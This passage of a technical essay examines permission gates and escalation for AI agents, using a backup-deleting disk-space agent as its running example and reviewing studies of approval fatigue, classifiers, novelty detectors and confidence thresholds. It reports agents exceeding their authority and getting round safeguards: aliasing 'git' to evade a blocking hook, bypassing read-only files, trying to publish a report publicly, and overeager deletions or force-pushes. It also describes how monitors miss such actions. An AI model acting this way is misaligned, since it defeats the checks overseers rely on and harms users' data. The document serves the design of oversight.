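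If approvers behave similarly, teaching them to recognize dangerous commands won't solve the problem. Raising the share of prompts that should be denied would help more. This is the best argument for handling unforeseen and constraint-breaking actions separately, because a reviewer who sees only those cases would have reason to expect problems. However, none of these experiments tested such an arrangement, and it would work only if the gate kept routine requests out.

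Another remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones, as many countries do by projecting images of weapons into airport luggage scans. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays had one. Students found more of the rare Ts when the experimenters added 50 displays with a known T and showed them the answer afterwards. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A company could plant fake dangerous prompts in the same way, but this would probably help least with actions that nobody foresaw, because someone has to think of the fake prompts first.

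### What a yes can miss

Even an attentive approver may not be able to tell that a request is unusual. Suppose the disk-space agent asks to run `backupctl set-retention 7` between a request to delete last month's logs and a request to check the disk. All three prompts show a short command and the same two buttons. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Here, the approver needs to know how many backups are older than seven days, which the command does not show.

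In a similar case in the permission game, players were asked to approve `npm run analyze`, a command that runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Here the script sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. They missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran hostile code.

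In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they checked unexpected requests more closely, but they first have to recognise that a request is unexpected. The gate often has information that would help, such as whether a rule required approval or no rule matched, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show it.

The approver may also lack authority over the rule at stake. For example, the administrator on duty has no authority over backup retention. Anthropic faced a related problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose typical user cannot read shell commands. It concluded that when approving an exception takes expertise the user lacks, administrators should set a fixed boundary instead. The same reasoning applies at least as well when the approver lacks authority.

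A "don't ask again" button makes this worse. The administrator who clicks it after seeing the retention command also changes the rules for later sessions, perhaps without meaning to act as the rule owner.

An approval also settles one case without recording why it arose. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's log entry for a permission decision contains the tool's name, whether the decision was accept or reject, and its source, such as a settings file or the user. The listed fields do not include the reason the call needed a decision. If the user approves a log deletion that matched an ask rule and then a retention change that matched no rule, the two entries can look alike. One missing rule could therefore lead to hundreds of approvals without these entries showing the cause.

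Past approvals are also a poor guide to what the missing rule should be. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A system that turned such approvals into permanent permissions could base a rule on someone's inattention.

### What happens after a refusal

A bare denial keeps the backups safe, but without an alert the rule owner learns nothing from it, and agents usually keep going. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, both without restrictions and under strict limits on network access, file changes and privileges. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so an agent that tried to reach a blocked website just got an error. On the 82 tasks still solvable under the limits, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that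 stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, almost all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it.

These workarounds were legitimate because the operating system enforced the limits throughout. Workarounds are more dangerous when the rules have gaps, because each one is a new action that the rules may not cover either. After a refusal, the disk-space agent might move the backups to a cheaper storage service or switch off the nightly copy. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around "restrictions nobody thought to write down."

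An agent's second attempt can be worse than its first. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The upload failed for technical reasons, but a refusal could have led to the same fallback.

A person who denies a request may not know what the agent does next. One of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In the disk-space example, an agent told "do not run this command" could still lose old backups in many other ways. Telling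 it "do not reduce the stock of backups by any means" would add a new constraint, which only the rule owner can properly set.

Explaining a denial solves part of the problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared bare refusals with refusals that told the agent which requirement it had not met. Across five models, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly, for example after getting confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Claude Code's auto mode also returns a reason, along with an instruction not to work around the block. But an explanation can only cite a requirement that exists, and for the retention change the gate could truthfully report only that no rule covers it.

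### The case against another tier

One objection is that every new tier adds complexity and another boundary to misjudge. If a gate escalates too many actions, the rule owner will tire as the approver did, and if it escalates too few, serious cases will stay among the routine prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that when a gate sorts actions too finely, the classifier becomes a maintenance burden.

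Yan's experiment supports this objection. One group decided whether to allow every action, and a second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

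Yan could not determine why this group approved more, and the day was simulated, so participants had nothing real to lose. The design also differs from an escalation tier because the same person wrote the rules and answered the prompts. Five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, but none of these was overreach, so the study did not test harmful actions outside the categories. Still, it shows that a more elaborate permission scheme can protect people less than a simple one. No study discussed here shows that an escalation tier would avoid this problem, so the objection stands.

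There is fairly good evidence against a second objection, that asking about every unknown action already closes the gap. The objection relies on the standard pattern that *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes, in which a person decides whatever the rules leave open. A prompt guarantees that person the chance to stop an action, but Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and many real users have turned their prompts off. This also counts against any escalation tier that sends its reviewers a steady stream of harmless cases.

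The remaining objection is that a good classifier could remove most of the need for escalation tiers. The 1,053-tester study supports this for dangerous commands of familiar kinds, and so do data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

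*Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports a less favourable outside test of auto mode, in which harm occurred in 62.7% of one benchmark's dangerous tasks. The rate was 6.9% for a system that also showed the approving model what each command would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Better classifiers may close that gap, but approving or denying one action does not change the rules, and a classifier has no authority to decide how long a company keeps its backups. Classifiers may help mainly by reducing routine prompts. Restricting where an agent can act also reduces them, and Anthropic reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Both measures would leave people more attention for the few cases that need a rule owner.

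A designer could also improve the existing tiers gradually by marking the prompts that no rule matched, sending them to the rule owner, logging why each decision was necessary, and explaining refusals to the agent. Together these changes make up most of an escalation tier. They may be enough for a server, but a car in traffic would still need a safe state to stay in until somebody answers.

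## Recognising an unforeseen or rule-breaking action

Before a gate can hold an action for the rule owner, it must detect that the action is unforeseen or would break a constraint. Designers can choose from at least six kinds of detector. The table applies each to the disk-space agent's proposal to shorten the backup retention period.

| Detector | What it checks | Would it flag the retention change? |
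|---|---|---|
| No matching rule | whether any rule covers the action | yes, unless a broad rule happens to match |
| Conflicting rules | whether two rules give different answers | only if two rules cover it |
| Constraint monitor | whether the action would break a stated limit | only if somebody wrote a limit on backups |
| Novelty score | how much the action differs from past ones | only if it looks different |
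| Model as judge | whether the action fits the user's request | perhaps, but "free disk space" can look like consent |
| The agent's own report | whether the agent says it is unsure | only if the agent has doubts and raises them |

### Gaps and conflicts in the rules

Reporting that no rule matched takes almost no work, but this detector misses actions that match an overly broad rule, such as the one allowing every `backupctl` command.

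Designers can look for such gaps before deployment. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a gate that reduces each tool call to a short record of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A language model fills in the facts that require reading text, but fixed rules make the decision. Before deployment, a solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a record r and a decision v such that

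Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Domain(r) means that record r is possible, P(r, v) means that the policy gives decision v for r, and A(r, v) means that this decision meets a safety requirement. A solution is therefore a possible action on which the policy breaks the requirement, because of a gap or a conflict. A language model then redrafts the policy, and the process repeats until the solver finds no solution and an administrator confirms the rules.

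Suppose the company requires the storage team's approval for any reduction in backups. Before any agent proposed a retention change, the solver would find that the broad `backupctl` rule permits one. But the solver will find no problem if nobody has written down the approval requirement, or if the record doesn't include whether an action reduces the backups.

When two rules conflict over an action, gates such as those in Claude Code and Codex resolve the conflict automatically without recording it. To detect a conflict, the gate would have to test all the rules and compare the results. It should report a conflict to the rule owner when nobody intended one rule to override the other, as when a standing setting protects the backup disk but today's instruction is to clear it. It shouldn't report every conflict, because operators often write a broad rule and a narrower exception on purpose.

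### Monitoring a fixed constraint

A constraint monitor checks each action against the system's constraints. In ActGov, for example, one constraint blocks outbound network actions that derive from untrusted content. Such a monitor gives a definite result, but its value depends on how the constraint is written and what information is available to check it.

A rule that blocks commands based on their text is easy to get around. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cite an Anthropic report in which the model Claude Mythos 5 defined `G` as another name for `git` to evade a hook that blocked `git` commands. A monitor that checked for effects, such as a change to the repository, would not have depended on the command's name.

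Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user from that point on. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. A judge model then looked at the effects, checking whether the agent had made the file writable or changed its contents by another route. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition to the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing the restriction. Kimi K3 continued, so it would have needed a monitor.

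The harm done by poor information is clearest in driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each trajectory proposed by a driving model against rules on collisions, lanes and drivable space. In simulation, adding the rule check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. But the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car had only a cautious fallback to replace the plans it rejected. Better scene detection and a set of recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%. Giving the system the simulator's true description of the scene raised it further, to 90.3%. The rules had not changed, so this last gain came from correcting what the car's perception had missed or misread.

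A monitor also cannot enforce a limit that nobody has written. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, gives the example of rules that must classify a hammer as a potential weapon.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how much a situation differs from past ones. It needs no rules and no examples of danger, only a record of normal operation. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used one for robots. An embedding model turns a description of what the robot observes into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e is the vector for the current observation and D is the set of vectors from past normal operation, the simplest score is

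s(e; D) = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖), taken over all eᵢ in D

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is therefore −1 if the observation exactly matches a past one, and rises as the closest past observation becomes less similar.

To set a threshold τ, the designer scores each past observation against all the others and picks the smallest value that is at least as high as a chosen share of the scores, such as 95%. A new observation counts as anomalous if its score is above τ.

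The same calculation works for an agent's actions. Suppose a toy embedding model uses two numbers per action, and the disk-space agent has three past actions on record:

| Past action | Vector | Highest similarity to another | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Delete old logs | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Check backup status | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −0.96 |

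The threshold τ must cover 95% of the three past actions, which means all three, so τ = −0.80. The agent downloads a manual page, with the vector (−0.6, 0.8). Its similarities to the three past actions are −0.6, 0 and 0.28, so its score of −0.28 is above the threshold. The agent then proposes the retention change, with the vector (0.28, 0.96). Its similarities are 0.28, 0.80 and 0.94, so its score of −0.94 is below the threshold. The detector flags a harmless download but passes a change that would destroy backups, because the command for the change resembles a status check.

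These vectors are invented, but Sinha and colleagues had the same difficulty with a simulated air taxi. A flying bird was normal and a swarming flock was an anomaly, although the two descriptions have similar meanings. For the disk-space agent, it would help to embed the command together with its expected consequences, such as the number of backups it would delete.

An unfamiliar observation may also be harmless. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the score only as a fast first stage. When it flagged an anomaly, a slower language model reasoned about whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing elsewhere. The fast stage ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone, while a reasoned answer from GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average. Given a varied enough record of normal operation, the fast stage also spotted anomalies better than GPT-4 did.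 GPT-4 was useful for judging whether an anomaly required a fallback. In the air-taxi tests, it chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

In later work, much of the slow reasoning happens before the emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, had language models list about ten general dangers for each setting, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Their system then measures how close a description of a place is to each danger, compared with descriptions of places known to be safe. It can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. The check takes about 0.01 seconds, while listing the dangers takes a model 4 to 16 seconds.

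On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe cases) was 90% with the best embedding model, but only 66% and 73% with two others. A designer would need examples of danger to know which model to choose. With this method, the score instead detects new examples of dangers that a person or model has already listed, so it may miss a danger outside the list.

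Other researchers have kept the fast stage and changed what it measures. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares images directly, which can also show where in the scene the anomaly is. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a slow vision-language model that checks for lack of progress with a fast check on whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. The fast check detected 99% of erratic failures in a box-closing task. In *ReAP* (2026), a small detector that runs at every step was faster and more accurate than RoboMeter, a vision-based monitor, in two sets of robot tests.

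A detector that runs at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would have about a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). *Progress Probes P²* (2026) therefore counts false positives per run, treating a successful run as a false positive if the detector's score passes the threshold at any time before the run ends.

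Too many interventions can make a system worse. AutoAgent0 compares its own approach with the two-stage method of Sinha and colleagues, adapted to its driving simulator. Success fell from 63.8% for the driving model alone to 48.8% with the method added. The paper attributes the drop to a possible mismatch with the difficult scenarios, which led to frequent interventions. Adding AutoAgent0's recovery manoeuvres raised success to 61.3%. Because a rival team adapted the method and tested it only once per route, this is weak evidence against the original design, but it shows that the method's results on a drone may not carry over to a car in traffic.

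### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode also has a fast stage that calls a slow one, but its stages check whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic described the design in March 2026. In the fast stage, a language model outputs only a decision on whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the model allows it. Otherwise, the same model processes the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

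Anthropic also varied what the classifier could read. Adding the agent's own explanations and the results of tool calls, which auto mode normally withholds, made it do worse on overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the decision. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

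Anthropic tested the final design on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both its fast and slow stages flag it, so the slow stage can only remove alarms. It removed about 810 of the fast stage's 850 false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had caught (1 − 0.83/0.934 ≈ 0.11).

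In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The user never mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. A classifier could make the same mistake with the disk-space agent, because the user did ask the agent to free space and may already have approved deleting some logs.

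The miss rate is also quite uncertain. A rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion p̂ estimated from n cases, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%, so the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice the reported one. The interval for the false-alarm rate is narrower, 0.3% to 0.5%, because that rate was measured on 10,000 calls. The fast stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, which isn't a whole number, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs.

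The interval also depends on the 52 actions being a random sample of overeager ones, but Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Assume that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier would catch 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 of them and wrongly block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be correct. In general, if π is the share of actions that are dangerous, r the share of these that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

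πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Without the slow stage, the fast stage would catch about 9 of 10 dangerous actions but raise 849 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The uncertainty from having just 52 test cases matters much less than the slow stage does, because it only moves the number of catches between about 7 and 9.

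Nobody has measured the real share of dangerous actions well, and it probably varies a lot with the work. In Lim and Neo's experiment, the behaviours they looked for appeared in 1% to 94% of audits, depending mostly on the scenario. They designed the scenarios to tempt the agent, so these are not everyday rates, but with such a wide range, a single figure for all uses would probably mean little.

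In auto mode a false alarm is usually a minor problem, because the agent gets the refusal and tries another way. It would be a bigger problem in an escalation tier. If the gate sent all 48 blocks to the rule owner, about 40 of the notices would concern harmless actions, which could bring back approval fatigue.

### Limits that nobody stated

An automatic checker can compare an action only with the limits it knows about. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a reference answer listing what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and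 the checker approved.

Overall, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the reference answers. These error rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17%, but the actions were different. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and type of object, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

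| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

In one test given to several models, adding tool results and facts about each object, such as its owner, left misses at around 60% when the request did not state its limits. When it did, the same additions cut misses from 9% to 1%. Stronger models did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

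The added sentences contained the same restrictions that the researchers used to label the actions, so some improvement was inevitable. Still, the result suggests that many apparent failures of judgement are gaps in the rules. A checker that can only allow or block cannot handle these actions well. It would need a third verdict for actions that the request neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids, which could send the case to the rule owner.

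Stating the limits also changes what agents do. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the extra sentences, no agent proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They built 500 harmless tasks containing traps, such as a cleanup job in a folder that also holds the only copy of a system's passwords. They kept a task only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They then used fixed rules to count a run as overeager if the agent triggered any trap.

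In a separate set of 76 tasks, the researchers ran Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 on the 500 tasks, which also varied in wording, files and distractions. A test that spells out the limits may therefore make an agent look safer than it is with ordinary requests.

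Researchers also disagree about where an unstated limit lies. *OverAct* (2026) defines the authorised scope as the smallest set of tools that can satisfy the request. That definition alone might favour the retention change, since one call to the backup tool could free all the space the user needs. *OverAct* therefore counts only tools that the user's words directly call for. Qu and colleagues also accept actions that the user authorised implicitly. A judge that follows the stricter definition will flag more actions, but neither definition is enough to establish what this particular user meant.

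### The agent's own report

An agent can also report its own doubts. It has read files and results that an outside checker may not see, and it can ask before it acts. But self-reporting works only if the agent notices that it is near a limit, and its stated confidence is useful only if it is usually right when it says it is sure.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents keep to their authority when nothing stops them. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, the researchers recorded the instruction, what would complete the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. In one task, the user asks for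 help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. The agents went outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action about as often, at 19.1%. *SNARE* (2026), with 10,000 runs, reports a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents, but it used different tasks, so the close match may be a coincidence.

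AuthorizationBench sorts the pressures on an agent into 14 triggers. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings:

- a vague scope
- a phrase with two plausible meanings
- an old instruction that no longer applies
- goals that compete without a ranking
- a standing setting that conflicts with the current instruction

Another seven are ordinary features of the surroundings:

- information left over from another session
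- so much material that the agent loses track of an early limit
- a tempting item next to the task
- a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one
- software that has changed since somebody wrote its documentation
- a shift in social norms
- a person without authority who makes an unauthorised action sound reasonable

The remaining two are malicious: text that directly orders an unauthorised action, and a forged policy or approval that overstates the agent's authority.

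In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the trigger, agents went outside their authorisation in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. A detector that looks only for attacks would therefore miss many unauthorised actions. In 91 pairs that differed in the stakes, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A detector that looks only for harm would therefore also miss many unauthorised actions.

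More reasoning did not reliably improve the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. None of the 12 pairings of model and framework showed a clear change after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An agent can reason at length about how to do a task without checking whether the user authorised each step.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They went outside authorisation in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. This association does not show that asking caused the lower rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort and area of work, but agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice, and those tasks may be safer anyway. The simulated user also always replied when asked and consistently refused unauthorised proposals, whereas real users may be absent, tired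 or unsure what they want. The researchers say studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

In the same results, about 77% of the runs that went outside authorisation included no consultation before the task was finished, so an escalation tier that relied on the agent to raise problems would not have been alerted by then. This figure may overstate how often such a tier would miss a problem, because it leaves out runs in which a question may have prevented the unauthorised action. The benchmark may also undercount violations, since its judge checked only for the actions listed for each task.

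The framework around the model may matter as much as the model's own caution. In the 500 tasks by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2% to 4.5% with three models. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had rates of 5.4% to 27.7% with the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code with its permission gate switched off. The frameworks differ in more than how often they ask, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking. A person rechecked 50 of the runs and found that about a quarter of those the rules had marked as overeager were not, all in one type of task. That error is too small to explain the gap between frameworks.

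## Setting the threshold for escalation

Many detectors express doubt about an action as a score or a probability, and a designer has to choose how much doubt is enough to hold the action. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with an escalation.

### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_l the cost of escalating, which is mostly somebody's time. Assume that a right action costs nothing and that whoever receives the escalation always decides correctly. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while escalating costs c_l. Escalating is cheaper when

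c_l < (1 − p)c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a wrong action to the burden of an escalation. Suppose an escalation takes ten minutes of an administrator's time. If the disk-space agent is about to delete a log that would take 40 minutes to rebuild, the ratio is 4, and the agent should escalate when p is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. If it is about to destroy backups, and the company would spend 1,000 minutes (about two working days) recreating lost files, the ratio is 100 and the threshold is 99%.

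The higher threshold is also much harder to check. An agent that is right 75% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting 11 cases in a row right, so 11 test cases without an error are fair evidence that it does better than that. Equally strong evidence that an agent is right more than 99% of the time takes 299 cases without an error, and there is no such record for an action that nobody foresaw.

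Researchers usually credit the rule to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on pattern recognition analysed systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The idea is older than that paper. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Flores from 1958, and *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) lists a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition as well as the 1970 one.

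*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a classifier with two labels. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the classifier should choose a label only when that label's probability is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, so the classifier should choose the label whether its probability is 88% or 96%. An agent therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value.

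Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually aren't in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For an agent, that could mean one threshold for deleting logs and another for editing settings, each based on the agent's record with that kind of action.

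### The thresholds language models use

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where language models put the threshold when they aren't given one. Eight models were given decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each prompt included an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers used the choices at different accuracy figures to estimate each model's "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

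The last column below turns each threshold t into the cost ratio it would suit, 1/(1 − t):

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

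A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The prompts didn't say how bad a wrong action would be compared with an escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else would get an agent that acts on much weaker evidence. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

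The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this inferred accuracy was higher than the real one. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real average of 78%, but in individual conditions the inferred figure ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

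A model can also be both overconfident and cautious. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred accuracy, 97%, but still escalated more than almost any other model. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that models may state a confidence level and then not use it when deciding whether to answer. An operator therefore has to test the model's decisions to escalate as well as its confidence.

Telling a model the costs helped some models more than others. The researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and counted how often the model made the choice that the rule requires at that ratio:

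| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B predicted better but also escalated less, so its choices about escalation did not improve.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy figure, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including in a domain left out of training. This result depends on having the accuracy figure in the prompt, though, which reduces the decision to arithmetic. Without the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold lies in that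 range, its score fell to between 48% and 68%. An unmapped action has no earlier cases to count, so nobody can supply this figure for it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only choices between two options with fixed, known costs. A maintenance agent chooses among many actions, and the company may not know what its old backups are worth until it needs one.

### When the confidence is too high

If an agent overstates p, its chance of being right, by an amount μ, it acts whenever the true p is above 1 − c_l/c_w − μ. Suppose the loss from a wrong action is 20 times the loss from escalating, so the right threshold is 0.95. An agent that overstates p by 0.2 will act when the true p is 0.75, because it believes p is 0.95. Its expected loss is then 0.25 × 20 = 5 times the loss from escalating.

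The excess over escalating is μ × c_w, which is four times c_l here, so the same overconfidence does more damage as c_w increases. At this ratio, an agent that understated its confidence by 0.2 would escalate everything, wasting at most c_l per action.

Some coding agents misjudge the probability of success by much more than 0.2. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each solution was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, against a true success rate of 35%; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%. At a cost ratio of 4, Gemini's average estimate is above the 75% threshold for acting, but at its true success rate the expected cost of acting is about three times that of escalating.

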